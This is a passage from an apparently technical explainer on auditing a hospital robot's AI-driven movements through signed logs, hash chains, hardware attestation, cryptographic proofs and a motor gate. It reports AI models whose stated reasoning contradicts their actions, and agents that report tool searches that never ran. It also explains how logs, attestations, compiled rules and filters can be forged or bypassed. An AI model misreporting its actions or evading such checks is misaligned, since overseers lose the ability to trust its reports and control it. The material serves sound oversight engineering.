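*Do What You Say* (Wu, Li et al., 2025) reports a similar gap in another robot arm. The model's written plans were 100% accurate on familiar tasks, and most failures came from the actions that followed, such as grasping the cream cheese after planning to pick up the soup. The researchers reduced the gap by simulating several action sequences and executing the one whose outcome best matched the plan.

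Even when the text and the movement agree, the text may not have produced the movement. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) used another model to judge whether five links between the scene, the written reasoning and the planned path of a car were consistent. All five were in 27.7% of one model's outputs on German roads, and in 61.4% after training that rewarded consistency. A model trained only for accurate driving wrote that it should slow down while it sped up. Foutter and colleagues point out that consistency is necessary for honest reasoning but does not establish it, because a model can compute its movement without using the text.

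How much an answer depends on the written reasoning also varies between models. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) found that fewer than 18% of the written steps were necessary to the answer in general-purpose language models, compared with 74% to 88% in OpenAI's o4-mini on five of six tasks. A hospital therefore cannot assume that one model's reasoning explains its actions just because another model's does.

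Asking the model directly worked much better in Grover's experiment. Grover gave GPT-6 Astra the camera images from the start of each trial and asked whether it would carry out the instruction. It declined all 15 harmful instructions and accepted all 15 harmless ones. A robot that ran this query before moving and stopped on a "no" would have a real check, although Grover tested the query only on recorded images. Software that the model does not control would still need to record the answer.

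### An ordinary log

On the hospital robot, the checking software could add a line to a text file after each check, recording the time, the chunk number and "pass" or "fail". This is better evidence than the model's statement because it comes from the program that did the checking. For everyday work, such as finding a rule that blocks too many deliveries, this log may be all that staff need.

The log is much weaker evidence after an accident. Abela, Colombo and colleagues, who are developing security monitors for robots, warn in *Runtime Verification for Trustworthy Computing* (2023) that intruders can forge logs to hide or fake evidence, and that sending the log to another computer may only move the problem there. An employee with the administrator's password could also forge the log. Replacing "fail" with "pass" takes a few seconds, and nothing in an ordinary text file reveals the change.

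### Signing the records and chaining them together

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes signed records for software agents that use tools such as email search. These agents sometimes report results from searches that never took place. In Basu's system, the model can only request a search. A separate program runs it and writes a receipt containing the tool's name, cryptographic hashes of the input and output, the time, and a few facts from the result. The program signs the receipt with a secret key that the model cannot access, so the model can still report a search that never happened but cannot produce a valid receipt for it.

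On a benchmark of 1,800 scenarios, the system detected 94.2% of references to tool calls that never happened and added less than 15 milliseconds per response. The same division of work would suit the hospital robot, with its model proposing a chunk and a separate program checking the chunk and signing the receipt.

Basu uses an HMAC, a fingerprint computed from the data and a secret key. Anyone who verifies an HMAC needs the same key and could therefore forge one. That is acceptable when one program on one computer both signs and verifies. A digital signature would be better for parties who may later blame each other, such as a hospital and a robot manufacturer after an accident, because they can verify it without the secret key.

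A signature also protects only the fields it covers. Basu's signature formula leaves out the number of results in a receipt, although Basu writes that changing this number would invalidate the signature. Someone could change 3 results to 5 and the signature would still be valid, but comparing the receipt with the original output would expose the change. On the hospital robot, the equivalent mistake would be to sign every field except "pass".

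Signing each record separately does not reveal missing records. An employee could delete the only record of a failed check, and all the remaining signatures would still be valid. A hash chain closes this gap by including in each record a fingerprint of the one before it:

cᵢ = H(recordᵢ, cᵢ₋₁)

Here H is a cryptographic hash and cᵢ is the fingerprint that goes into the next record. If somebody deletes record 812 or changes a single word in it, the fingerprint in record 813 no longer matches the record before it. To hide this, they would have to rebuild and re-sign every later record, which requires the secret key.

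Someone could delete records from the end of the chain without being detected, because the shorter chain is still valid. An intruder who has taken over the robot may also be able to sign a new chain with its key. The robot can limit both problems by sending its latest fingerprint once a minute to a computer that neither the hospital nor the manufacturer controls. At 4,500 chunks an hour, nobody could then rewrite more than about the last 75 records unnoticed.

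Abela and colleagues adapt a file system called SealFS for a similar purpose. A separate security device generates a stream of random numbers, which the robot uses to authenticate its log, and investigators keep a copy of the stream elsewhere. If an intruder takes full control of the robot, investigators can still authenticate the entries logged before then. The intruder can still damage the log, but investigators can detect the damage.

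### What one record has to contain

Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, designed a record for a different purpose, showing how an AI model scored an application for research funding. Bicakci began with the ways the process could go wrong. The agency might use the wrong model or scoring guide, give the model a shortened application, or change the score afterwards. The record therefore ties together fingerprints of the application, the model and the scoring guide, along with the time and the result. The same exercise for the hospital robot gives this list:

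| Field | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Model | After an overnight update, an investigator cannot tell which version proposed the movement |
| Safety settings | A pass against an arm limit of 400 mm/s looks the same as a pass against 250 mm/s |
| Rule set | A pass under an old rule set with no fasting rule looks like a pass under the current one |
| Sensor input | The check may have used an image from before a visitor entered the aisle |
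| Proposed action | Somebody can attach the pass for a harmless chunk to a dangerous one |
| Result | The record shows that a check ran, but not whether the chunk passed |
| Time | Nobody can tell whether the check finished before the motors started |
| One-time number | Somebody can present a genuine pass from yesterday as today's |

The verifier chooses a new, unpredictable one-time number, or nonce, for each request, so a record containing that number cannot have existed before the request. The time in the record does not guarantee this, because it comes from the robot's clock, which may be wrong or which somebody may have set back.

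A record for one chunk on the way to bed 12 might look like this, with each fingerprint shortened to eight characters:

```
record number     2871
robot             ward-robot-07
check program     5be1...90c4
model             a41c...07de   version 3.2
safety settings   77f0...1b3a   arm 250 mm/s, base 1.0 m/s,
                                distance 0.5 m, area W4
rule set          c09d...e512   version 14
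sensor data       1d6b...a8f3   captured 10:42:07.310
scene estimate    93ce...4471   nearest person 1.42 m
proposed chunk    e8a2...5c09   16 actions, 0.8 s
result            PASS          arm still, base 0.60 m/s,
                                smallest distance 0.94 m
check finished    10:42:07.545
one-time number   6f31...d2b8
previous record   b7e4...0f16
signature         3a90...c77d   covers every line above
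```

In this chunk, the base drives straight towards a stationary person. It covers 0.48 m in 0.8 seconds, reducing the distance between them from 1.42 m to 0.94 m.

The record has separate fingerprints for the raw sensor data and for the scene estimate that the software derived from it. Bicakci similarly distinguishes the application as submitted from the cleaned-up version given to the model. An investigator needs both the sensor data and the scene estimate. If the person was 1.1 m away, the scene estimate shows that the check used the wrong distance, and the sensor data can show whether the software misread a good image or the image was poor.

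Each record takes roughly 500 bytes, so a robot that worked without a break would produce about 20 GB of records a year. The sensor data behind them are much larger. If each inference used 1 MB of images and laser readings, the robot would produce 4.5 GB of sensor data an hour. The hospital has to keep those data because nobody can reconstruct an image from its fingerprint. It could encrypt the images to protect patients' privacy and delete most of them after a few days if nothing has happened, but the records for the deleted images would then be much less useful.

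### How remote attestation works

A valid signature shows only that something with access to the key signed the record. Suppose an intruder replaces the check with a program that always returns "pass". If that program can use the signing key, it will produce a valid chain of signed records without checking any chunks.

Remote attestation addresses this by having the hardware identify the program. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected region of a processor and its memory that other software, including the operating system, cannot read or alter. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that the hardware signs its reports with a key derived from a built-in secret. In the standard terms, which *TrustMee* (2026) gives, an attester produces the evidence, a verifier examines it, and a relying party acts on the verdict. For the hospital robot, these could be the robot's protected processor,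 a hospital server and the gate that holds the motors.

The process has four steps:

1. **Measurement.** As the check program loads into the protected region, the hardware computes a cryptographic hash of it, m = H(program).
2. **Commitment.** The program takes its input x, which includes the sensor data, the chunk, the settings, the rules and the verifier's one-time number. It runs the check, obtains the result r and computes d = H(x, r).
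3. **Signature.** The hardware signs m and d together.
4. **Verification.** The verifier confirms that the signing key belongs to genuine hardware, using a certificate from the hardware's maker. It then compares m with the value for the approved program, recomputes d from x and r, and confirms that x contains the one-time number it sent.

Raising the speed limit inside the check program changes m. Swapping the chunk or turning a fail into a pass means d no longer matches. Editing m or d in the signed report to hide either change makes signature verification fail.

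Many attestation systems only identify the software. *VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) points out that ordinary attestation establishes what is installed on a device but not what the device computes afterwards. The hospital robot could attest at seven in the morning that it has the right check program, then never run it. With the commitment in the second step, the attestation is also evidence that the program ran on a particular inference. This works because the verifier knows the program's code, and so knows that the program computes d from the same data it checks.

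The usefulness of m therefore depends on what people know about the program. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) distinguishes proving a program's identity from proving that it is harmless. It adds that a measurement identifies good code only if it can be traced to source code that somebody has audited and that others can rebuild with an identical result. If the hospital robot's check program mistook centimetres for millimetres, every attestation would still correctly identify the faulty program. Someone independent of the manufacturer should read the source code, build the program from it and publish the expected value of m.

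### Proof-of-Guardrail

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built and tested such a system for chat agents in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*. A developer may advertise that an agent has a safety filter, but a user who reaches the agent over the internet cannot see whether the filter runs. The developer could publish the whole agent to prove that it does, but may want to keep the agent's instructions secret.

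Proof-of-Guardrail keeps the developer's agent private but makes the filter and the wrapper program around it open source. The hardware measures the filter and wrapper as they load into the protected region. The agent loads afterwards, so it isn't part of the measurement. The wrapper passes the agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls through the filter, then requests an attestation that covers the user's message and the agent's answer. The user can check this attestation against the public source code.

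Jin and colleagues ran the system on Amazon's cloud service and tampered with it. They changed a line of the filter's code 10 times, a random byte of the attestation 100 times and the agent's answer 100 times. Verification detected every change. It caught the code changes through the measurement, the attestation changes through the signature and the answer changes through the commitment.

Running the filter and generating answers took 25% to 38% longer in the protected region than on an ordinary server. Producing an attestation took another 97.8 milliseconds on average, and verifying it took 5.1. If these figures carried over to the hospital robot, a trajectory check that normally takes 82 milliseconds, such as LARC's, would take up to 113, and the whole process about 216. That fits within an 800-millisecond chunk, but if the robot had to wait for the attestation, its sensor data would be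 older by the time it moved. Someone walking at 1.2 m/s covers about 12 cm in the 103 milliseconds spent producing and verifying the attestation, and the distance check would need to allow for this. If the attestation were needed only for a later investigation, the robot could produce it while already moving.

Jin and colleagues warn against interpreting or advertising their system as proof of safety. One filter they attested, Llama Guard 3, found only 54% of the unsafe items in their test, so the other 46% would get past it with a valid attestation. Of the items it flagged, 41% were safe. A malicious developer could get more harmful answers past the filter by studying it, since it is public, to find what it misses. The private agent also runs inside the protected region, so a flaw in the wrapper could let the agent bypass the filter.

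The attestation also doesn't cover Llama Guard itself, which ran on an outside service that the attested program called over the internet. The attestation shows that the program was written to make that call, but the user still has to trust the service to run the right model and return its real answer. A hospital robot that sent its chunks to a remote safety model would have the same weakness, and would also depend on the ward's wireless network.

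In the Telegram version, the commitment covers the agent's answer but not the user's message, so someone could show a genuine attested "No" beside a question the agent was never asked. On the hospital robot, the same omission would produce a genuine "pass" with no evidence of which chunk or scene it concerned.

### What changes on a robot

The most important difference is who holds the hardware. In Proof-of-Guardrail, the user distrusts the developer, but both trust Amazon to guard the machine and measure the program correctly. The hospital robot's processor is inside the robot, which is kept overnight in a hospital cupboard or a manufacturer's workshop. After an accident, the people best able to open it may be the ones under investigation. Physical access makes hardware protection harder to rely on, and Kiri and colleagues exclude physical attacks from their guarantees for this kind of device.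 Attestation on a robot is therefore strong evidence that a remote intruder or a careless software update has not altered the check, but weaker evidence that the owner has not. Regular inspection, tamper-evident seals and copies of the records kept elsewhere would make it more convincing.

The verifier also has to know which robot produced the evidence. A hospital with two identical robots could receive a valid attestation from the one in the corridor and use it to let the one beside the bed start moving. Feng and colleagues note that an authenticated device identity can tie the evidence to one machine. The hospital would need to keep a list matching each robot's attestation key to its serial number, and update it whenever a technician replaced a processor.

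Sensor input is harder to verify than a chat message. A chat user wrote the message and can recompute its fingerprint, but nobody outside the robot knows exactly what its camera recorded. If ordinary software reads the camera and passes the image to the protected program, an intruder can substitute an image of an empty aisle, and the attestation will be valid for that image.

Kiri and colleagues' system, VECODI, prevents this by putting the code that reads the sensor and the code that runs the model in one attested program. The hardware stops other software from interfering with that program while it runs, and signs the result together with a counter so that reuse can be detected. The verifier does not need to see the image, which would help protect patients' privacy. On a small microcontroller, the protection added 0.83 milliseconds to an inference of about 1.16 seconds, and signing added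 another 230 milliseconds.

The neural network in that test occupied only 76 kilobytes, whereas a vision-language-action model can have billions of parameters. The hospital robot could protect only the check, which can be a much smaller program, and leave the model outside. The attestation would then show that the check ran on this chunk. The "model" line in the record would depend on unprotected software reporting the version correctly, but that is a reasonable compromise because a dangerous chunk should fail the check wherever it came from.

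VECODI also disables interrupts while the attested program runs, so the processor cannot respond to anything else until the program finishes. A processor that is unavailable for more than a second cannot run a servo loop that needs up to 1,000 updates a second, so a robot using this method would need a separate processor for the attested check.

Having the attested program read the camera directly protects the image only after it leaves the sensor. If a curtain hides a patient, or a photograph of an empty aisle covers the lens, the program will process a genuine but misleading image. Comparing the camera with a laser scanner could expose the photograph, but if the curtain blocks both sensors, the patient will still be missing from an authentic record.

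## Proving mathematically that the rules were applied

Attestation relies on protected hardware, and the people who own a robot may be able to open that hardware. A cryptographic proof relies on mathematics instead. A program called the prover attaches some extra data to a result, and anybody with an ordinary computer can verify it. What this establishes depends on the statement that the prover proves, and people often confuse two statements:

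- This model produced this output.
- This output satisfies these rules.

A model can correctly compute a dangerous movement, and a technician could write a chunk of movements by hand, without using the model, that keeps to every limit.

Proving that a model produced a given output also takes far more computation than proving that a chunk respects the arm's speed limit. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) defines verifiable inference as certifying that a prediction is exactly what the specified model outputs for the declared input. Every weight in the model can affect that output, so the proof has to cover the whole network, which may have billions of weights. Whether a chunk respects the speed limit depends only on its 16 speeds and the limit.

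### Turning a rule into an expression that equals zero

Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, translates written rules into arithmetic. Each rule becomes an expression that equals zero when the rule holds and is positive when it does not:

| Rule | Expression |
|---|---|
| A equals B | (A − B)² |
| Both of two rules hold | The sum of their expressions |
| At least one of two rules holds | The product of their expressions |
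| Every number in a list is below a limit | 0 if they all are, otherwise 1 |

Suppose a short arm movement has three speeds, 180, 240 and 250 mm/s, and the ward has approved only tool number 7, a gripper for cups. The rule is that the tool is number 7 and no speed exceeds 250. Gabbay's comparison is a strict "less than", so for whole numbers "at most 250" becomes "less than 251". The whole rule is then (tool − 7)² + R, where R is 0 if every speed is below 251 and 1 otherwise:

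```
tool 7, speeds 180, 240, 250:   (7 − 7)² + 0 = 0   pass
tool 7, speeds 180, 240, 260:   (7 − 7)² + 1 = 1   fail
tool 9, speeds 180, 240, 260:   (9 − 7)² + 1 = 5   fail
```

Only whether the total is zero or positive matters, so the 5 does not mean that the last movement is five times as dangerous. Squaring the errors prevents them from cancelling out. Otherwise, the errors from a tool number that was 2 too high and a zone number that was 2 too low would add up to zero, and the movement would pass.

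If the ward later approves tool 12 as well, the first part becomes (tool − 7)² × (tool − 12)². Tool 12 gives 25 × 0 = 0, and tool 9 gives 4 × 9 = 36.

Small mistakes in the translation can let an unsafe movement pass. If the software records backward movement as a negative speed, a rule that only requires speeds below 251 would accept −400, so it also needs a lower limit. Rounding is another risk, because proof systems work with whole numbers. *Hermes' Seal* (Hasan, Vassilev and colleagues, 2026), which describes a proof system for cars, multiplies each decimal by a fixed factor and drops any digits left after the decimal point. With a factor of 1, a speed of 250.9 mm/s would become 250 and pass, but with a factor of 10 it would become 2,509 and fail against the scaled limit of 2,500.

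Rules about a whole movement need intermediate values. Gabbay's example is a table that calculates 2² step by step, with one column for each step and a pointer to the column it builds on. A table with the right answer but a missing step fails. The hospital robot could prove its distance rule in a similar way. In the sample record in the previous section, the base starts 1,420 mm from a person and gets 30 mm closer with each action. Writing dᵢ for the distance after action i, the table would have to satisfy

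(dᵢ − dᵢ₋₁ + 30)² = 0 for every i from 1 to 16,

with every distance at least 500. The last distance is 940 mm, so the chunk passes.

### How a verifier can accept a result without repeating the work

A comparison such as "less than 251" is not a polynomial equation, so the software has to express it another way. One common method is to subtract the speed from the 250 mm/s limit and write the difference in eight binary digits. At 240 mm/s the difference is 10, or 00001010. Each digit b must satisfy b(b − 1) = 0, which is true only of 0 and 1, and the digits multiplied by their place values must add up to the difference. At 260 mm/s the difference is −10, which no combination of eight binary digits can produce.

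The proof then works roughly as follows:

1. Somebody compiles the rule into polynomial equations, known as a circuit, and publishes a key for verifying proofs.
2. The prover fills in a table with the speeds, digits and other intermediate values for the 16 actions. It turns each row into a polynomial that passes through the row's values, then combines these polynomials as the rule requires. The result, E(X), is zero at X = 1, 2, …, 16 exactly when all 16 actions comply.
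3. E(X) is zero at those points exactly when it equals (X − 1)(X − 2)…(X − 16) × Q(X) for some polynomial Q(X). The prover calculates Q and publishes short fingerprints of the polynomials, called commitments, so it cannot change them afterwards.
4. A cryptographic hash of the commitments determines an unpredictable number r.
5. The prover reveals the polynomials' values at r, with evidence that they match the commitments. The verifier checks that E(r) equals (r − 1)(r − 2)…(r − 16) × Q(r).

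If one action breaks the rule, the two sides are different polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree 1,000 or less agree at no more than 1,000 points, so the test will almost certainly detect the difference if r is drawn from a large enough range. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a system for proving the output of language models, draws such numbers from about 2¹²⁴ possibilities. The verifier tests one point whether the table has 16 columns or a million, which is why cryptographers call such a proof succinct.

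Most proof systems keep only the remainder after dividing by a prime number, which can undermine Gabbay's translation. If the prime were 5, errors of 1 and 4 from two broken rules would add up to 5, leaving a remainder of 0, the same result as if both rules had been followed. A compiler has to rule this out, for example by proving each condition separately. Solberg's prime is about 2.1 billion, and every equation in the system has bounds that keep the numbers below it.

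Proving mathematically that a rule was applied to three speeds and a tool number takes far more work than checking the rule directly. A hospital server that receives the chunk can compare 16 speeds with the limit of 250 in less than a microsecond. A proof becomes useful when the check is long or when the verifier isn't allowed to see the data, such as the positions of patients.

### From proof-carrying code to proof-carrying actions

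Gabbay compares these certificates to proof-carrying code, which George Necula described in 1997. The supplier of a program includes a proof that the program satisfies the recipient's safety policy, and the recipient checks the proof before running the program. The recipient does not have to trust the supplier, and one proof is enough until the program changes.

Necula's method requires a proof about the code itself. For the hospital robot, the proof might show that no input can make a small speed-limiting program release a command above 250 mm/s. The method would be much harder to apply to the whole vision-language-action model. Gabbay's method treats the model as a black box and requires a new certificate for each action or chunk of actions.

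A certificate contains the identity of the rule and compiler version, the action, the public data, the verification key, a fingerprint of the proof system's settings, and the proof. Gabbay does not list a one-time number or the robot's identity, so a hospital would have to include both in the public data. Gabbay also leaves it to future work to measure the computing resources such certificates need.

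### Proving a safety rule for a car

Hasan and colleagues have measured the cost of a similar proof. In their example, a car tells other vehicles where a stop sign is and proves that it is far enough away to stop, without revealing its speed or exact position. The required distance is

d = vt + v²/(2μg),

where v is the speed, t the reaction time, μ the friction coefficient of the road and g the acceleration due to gravity. At 30 mph with a one-second reaction time, the car needs 13.4 m to react and 12.2 m to brake, or 25.6 m in total.

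On a computer with a consumer graphics card, preparing and generating the proof took 8 milliseconds and verifying it took 1. Without the graphics card, the times were 18 and 3 milliseconds. The proof is about 128 bytes. If the hospital robot's rule check took about as long, it would add around 1% to the duration of a 0.8-second chunk.

This is so fast because the proof leaves out the neural network that found the sign. The circuit takes the object's label, the network's confidence and the distances as inputs, then checks the rule. A second proof, which took 87 milliseconds to generate, covers the scoring of an object detector on five test images. It correctly certified that the detector failed, because the detector had missed one of five safety-critical objects.

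The stop-sign example also shows how a compiled rule can differ from the written one. The written rule returns "safe" only if the car has detected the sign with enough confidence and is far enough away from it, but the published circuit returns "safe" if the car is far enough away or has not detected the sign. A car that missed the sign could therefore produce a valid proof that it was safe.

The circuit has another weakness. Hasan and colleagues say that it encodes the stopping-distance formula, but as published it only compares two distances that the car supplies. The car's speed appears only in a commitment, so a fast car could enter a slow car's stopping distance and other drivers could not tell, although an authority that later opened the commitment could. Engineers test a speed limit by exceeding it, and somebody independent should likewise test a compiled rule with cases that ought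 to fail.

Hasan and colleagues use the Groth16 proof system, which needs secret random numbers to create its keys. Anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs, so they have a regulator create the keys and require it to destroy the numbers. For the hospital robot, the manufacturer should not create the keys alone. Each set of keys also works for only one circuit. If the 250 mm/s limit is fixed in the circuit, the hospital needs new keys whenever it changes the limit. It can avoid this by making the limit a public input, but then the verifier has to confirm that the input is the approved number.

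Proof systems such as Halo2 and STARKs avoid this secret setup, but their proofs are typically larger.

### Proving a whole inference

To prove that a model produced an output, engineers first replace the model's arithmetic. Neural networks normally use floating-point numbers, and Solberg explains that the results can change with the order of the additions. A proof needs an exact answer, so they convert the model to whole numbers. They then express it as a layered arithmetic circuit, as *zkComposer* (2026) describes.

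*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) identifies three building blocks of these proofs. A commitment fixes the weights, so the provider cannot switch to another model unnoticed. A lookup covers steps that are awkward to write as polynomials, such as exponentials, by showing that each input-output pair appears in a published table. A sumcheck covers the matrix multiplications that make up most of the network.

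Each number in a matrix product is a sum of smaller products. Suppose those products are 3, 5, 2 and 7, so the sum is 17. The formula

f(x, y) = 3 − x + 2y + 3xy

gives these four numbers when x and y are each 0 or 1. The sumcheck then goes like this:

1. The prover states that the total is 17 and sends 8 + x, which is f(x, 0) + f(x, 1). The verifier tries x = 0 and x = 1 and gets 8 + 9 = 17.
2. The verifier picks a random x, say 4, which gives 8 + 4 = 12. The prover now has to justify 12.
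3. The prover sends −1 + 14y, which is f(4, y). The verifier tries y = 0 and y = 1 and gets −1 + 13 = 12.
4. The verifier picks a random y, say 3, which gives 41, and uses the commitments to confirm that f(4, 3) is 41.

A prover who falsely claimed a total of 18 would have to send a different line from the correct one in the first step. Two different lines cross at one point at most, so a random x almost always leaves the prover with another false number to justify, which the verifier detects at the end using the commitments. Adding four numbers directly is easier, but this method needs only about 20 rounds for a sum of a million terms.

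The time needed to generate these proofs has fallen quickly. VGG16, an image-recognition network from 2014, is a common test. Peng and colleagues list a 2020 system that took eight hours to prove one of its inferences and a 2021 system, zkCNN, that took 88.3 seconds. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) reports 2.2 seconds per image for a newer system, zkPyTorch. Hasan and colleagues argue that proving a whole model is too slow for a car, citing 20 to 30 seconds for zkCNN and 52.9 seconds for ZKML, a 2024 system. Those figures are now out of date, but even 2.2 seconds is longer than the hospital robot's 0.8-second chunk.

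Provers can now handle large language models too. Anthropic released FlashProve in November 2026 and tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters that uses about 17 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word). According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the prover handles about 110 tokens a second on one H100, a data-centre graphics processor. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens with the same model.

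FlashProve's rate of 110 tokens a second measures throughput, not delay. Solberg notes that it reaches this rate with batches of 24 requests of 1,024 tokens each, so a whole batch takes nearly four minutes. For a robot, the delay for one token is a more useful measure. *Maverick* (2026), which describes a faster way for a client to check a remote model, reports that FlashProve takes 58.8 seconds to prove the next token after a 1,024-token prompt.

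Here are the costs of three whole-model provers beside Hasan and colleagues' stop-sign rule:

| System | Size of model | Time to prove | Size of proof | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | 13 minutes for 2,048 tokens | Under 200 kB | Under 3 s |
| Sable (2026) | 32 billion | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 135 MiB | 19 s |
| FlashProve (2026) | 400 billion | 58.8 s for one token after 1,024 | 19 MB | 17–21 s |
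| Stop-sign rule (2026) | No model in the proof | 8 ms | 128 bytes | 1 ms |

DeepProve, from the company Lagrange, works with much smaller language models and proves a whole generated answer at once. Xia and colleagues list its speed as 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and 86 for a version of Gemma 3 with 270 million. It runs on ordinary server processors, and verification takes 1 to 3.7 seconds. Lagrange says it has demonstrated DeepProve with software from Anduril, a defence company, but that does not establish that the proofs are fast enough for controlling a moving machine.

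### Delay and hardware

A proof of the whole inference would arrive too late to release the hospital robot's next chunk. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove an answer as to compute it, and Help Net Security puts FlashProve's overhead at 72 to 94 times. Both are far below the 100,000 to 1,000,000 times that *Jolt Atlas* (2026) gives for general-purpose provers. At Sable's ratio, proving a robot inference of 50 to 300 milliseconds would take about 2 to 15 seconds, and verification would add more. This estimate is rough because Solberg tested language models, not models that control robots.

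FlashProve's hardware requirements also make it a poor fit for a small robot. It needs a graphics processor with 80 GB of memory and a host computer with about 290 GB, so the robot would have to send its data to a server.

Proving only the rule check largely removes both problems, and the gate can run the check without identifying which model produced the chunk. An investigator may still want to know which model it was, for example to find out whether an update caused the accident.

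Another option is to prove that a small model chose the action. The small network in FEARL, the split policy described earlier, probably has only a few thousand weights, compared with 15 million in the VGG16 network used to test zkCNN. Because FEARL's small network has already been through verification, this proof would give more assurance than one about an unverified model. It would still not cover the large model that provides the small one's input.

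A hospital could also prove inferences only when there is an audit. If each proof took 58.8 seconds, proving an hour of the robot's work would take about 74 hours on an H100. Proving the 75 chunks from the last minute before an accident would take about 74 minutes, and an investigator could easily wait that long.

A later proof works only if the robot saved the inputs and recorded their fingerprints at the time. Otherwise the manufacturer could choose more convenient inputs afterwards. The robot must also have run the same whole-number version of the model that the proof uses. In Solberg's tests on ordinary text, that version's top choice of token matched the original model's at only 86.3% of positions, so the proof might not reproduce what a robot running the original model did. The record must also include any random numbers the model used. Sable can prove choices made with a recorded random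 seed, but FlashProve does not check random sampling.

A manufacturer that wants to keep its model's weights secret can use some of these systems only a limited number of times. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that they would reveal a private model's weights after about 20,000 proofs. The hospital robot starts that many chunks in less than five hours. FlashProve hides the weights, and one 39-minute preparation covers about 16 million requests.

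*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that trades certainty for speed. The provider commits to every intermediate value in the network, then reveals the values and weights along a sampled path. The commitment took 5.8 milliseconds and verification took 12.44 milliseconds, whereas zkLLM took 388.3 seconds to prove an inference of the language model Llama-2-7B. A sample can miss a change elsewhere in the network, so the method suits repeated audits better than a decision about one dangerous chunk.

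### Correct calculations with false inputs

A proof of the inference confirms only that the approved network gave a particular answer, not that the answer is correct, and faster hardware will not change that. A proof of the rule check has the same limit as the trajectory certificates described earlier. If the software puts a person in the wrong place, the proof is valid only for the estimated position.

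A dishonest prover can also deliberately enter false numbers. Hasan and colleagues acknowledge that their proof does not show the car ran the claimed model on real sensor data. Hiding the inputs makes this problem worse because the verifier cannot compare them with anything. Gabbay points out that a proof is equally valid when the rule itself is inadequate.

One remedy is to have the sensor sign its readings and make the signature check part of the proof. The prover could then use only numbers from that sensor. This would stop somebody from typing in a larger distance, although a genuine reading can still be misleading.

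### Choosing between proof and attestation

| | Attestation of the check | Proof of the rule check | Proof of the whole inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust required | The hardware's maker, the chip's physical protection and the approved program | The cryptography, the compiled rule and, in some systems, whoever created the keys | The cryptography and the published commitment to the model |
| Delay | About 0.1 s in Jin and colleagues' tests | About 9 ms for the stop-sign rule, including verification | Seconds to minutes |
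| What it establishes | This program ran on this input and returned this result | These numbers satisfy this rule | This model gives this output for this input |

The rule proof was faster than the attestation, but the two tests involved different work on different machines. Attestation can cover a long, complicated check with little extra delay, but the time to generate a proof grows with the number of conditions, according to Hasan and colleagues. The stop-sign rule has only a few conditions, and checking the whole arm against every object around a bed would need many more.

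Attestation also has an advantage with sensor data, because a protected program can read the sensor directly. Hasan and colleagues suggest adding protected hardware to their system for this reason. But if the hospital robot has a protected program that reads the scanner, the same program can check the distance, and one attestation can cover both steps. An investigator who has the saved data can also repeat the check without a mathematical proof.

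Attestation therefore seems better for the hospital's daily work. A proof is worthwhile when the verifier does not trust the hardware and is not allowed to see the data. For example, after an accident, a patient's lawyer might want to know whether the approved model produced the chunk, but the manufacturer might refuse to reveal the model's weights.

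## Making motion depend on the check, and testing that it does

A signed record or mathematical proof can't by itself stop a robot from moving after a failed check, so the robot needs a gate that keeps the motors still until the check passes. On the hospital robot, this gate could be a small, separate controller between the model's computer and the motors. It would forward a chunk to the arm and base only if it had a valid, recent record that the chunk had passed.

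### How the gate works

The gate handles each chunk in five steps:

1. The model's computer sends a chunk. The gate stores a copy, computes the copy's fingerprint and issues a one-time number.
2. The check program reads the sensors, checks the chunk and returns a signed record that includes the number.
3. The gate verifies the signature, then compares the robot's identity and the fingerprints of the settings, rule set and chunk with the values it expects.
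4. If the result is a pass and the record has not expired, the gate sends its stored copy to the motor controllers and cancels the number.
5. Otherwise it sends nothing, and the robot stops or stays where it is.

The gate has to send its own copy of the chunk it checked. If it fetched the chunk again from the model's computer after the check passed, a fault or an intruder could substitute a different one.

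These steps work only if the model has no other way to reach the motors. The motor controllers should accept commands only from the gate, and the model's computer should have no access to the signing key or the gate's software. On the four-legged robot described earlier, a gate that controlled only the arm would not stop the base from moving and hitting someone. Engineers also need to look for less obvious routes, such as a maintenance port.

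A gate can withhold commands, power or both. Withholding commands is fast enough to do for every chunk, but a faulty motor controller might keep following the last command it received. Cutting the power prevents that, but doing so for every chunk, at 4,500 chunks an hour, would wear out a contactor rated for a million operations in about nine days. The hospital robot could therefore withhold commands for each chunk and cut the power only if the motors turned without permission or failed to stop.

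The permission to move should also expire unless the gate keeps renewing it. If the gate crashes or a cable comes loose, the renewals end and the robot stops, which engineers call failing closed.

### Policy-constrained execution

*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) defines a similar arrangement called policy-constrained execution. The system may carry out an action only after evaluating it against an explicit set of rules, and it must be able to observe and interrupt the action until it ends. A gate that checked once before a whole errand and did nothing afterwards would not meet this definition.

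In their design, the model cannot command the motors directly. It requests a named skill, such as grasping an object. Each skill's description lists the conditions for using it, the permissions it needs, its level of risk and how to undo it. An admission step decides whether the skill may run in this setting, and can accept, reject or defer the request, or escalate it to a person. A policy step then examines details such as speed and force, and can allow, modify, deny or escalate the request. On the ward, the admission step might reject "serve a drink" because the robot has no permission to serve drinks there. The policy step might allow "drive to bed 12" but reduce the speed from 1.0 to 0.5 m/s.

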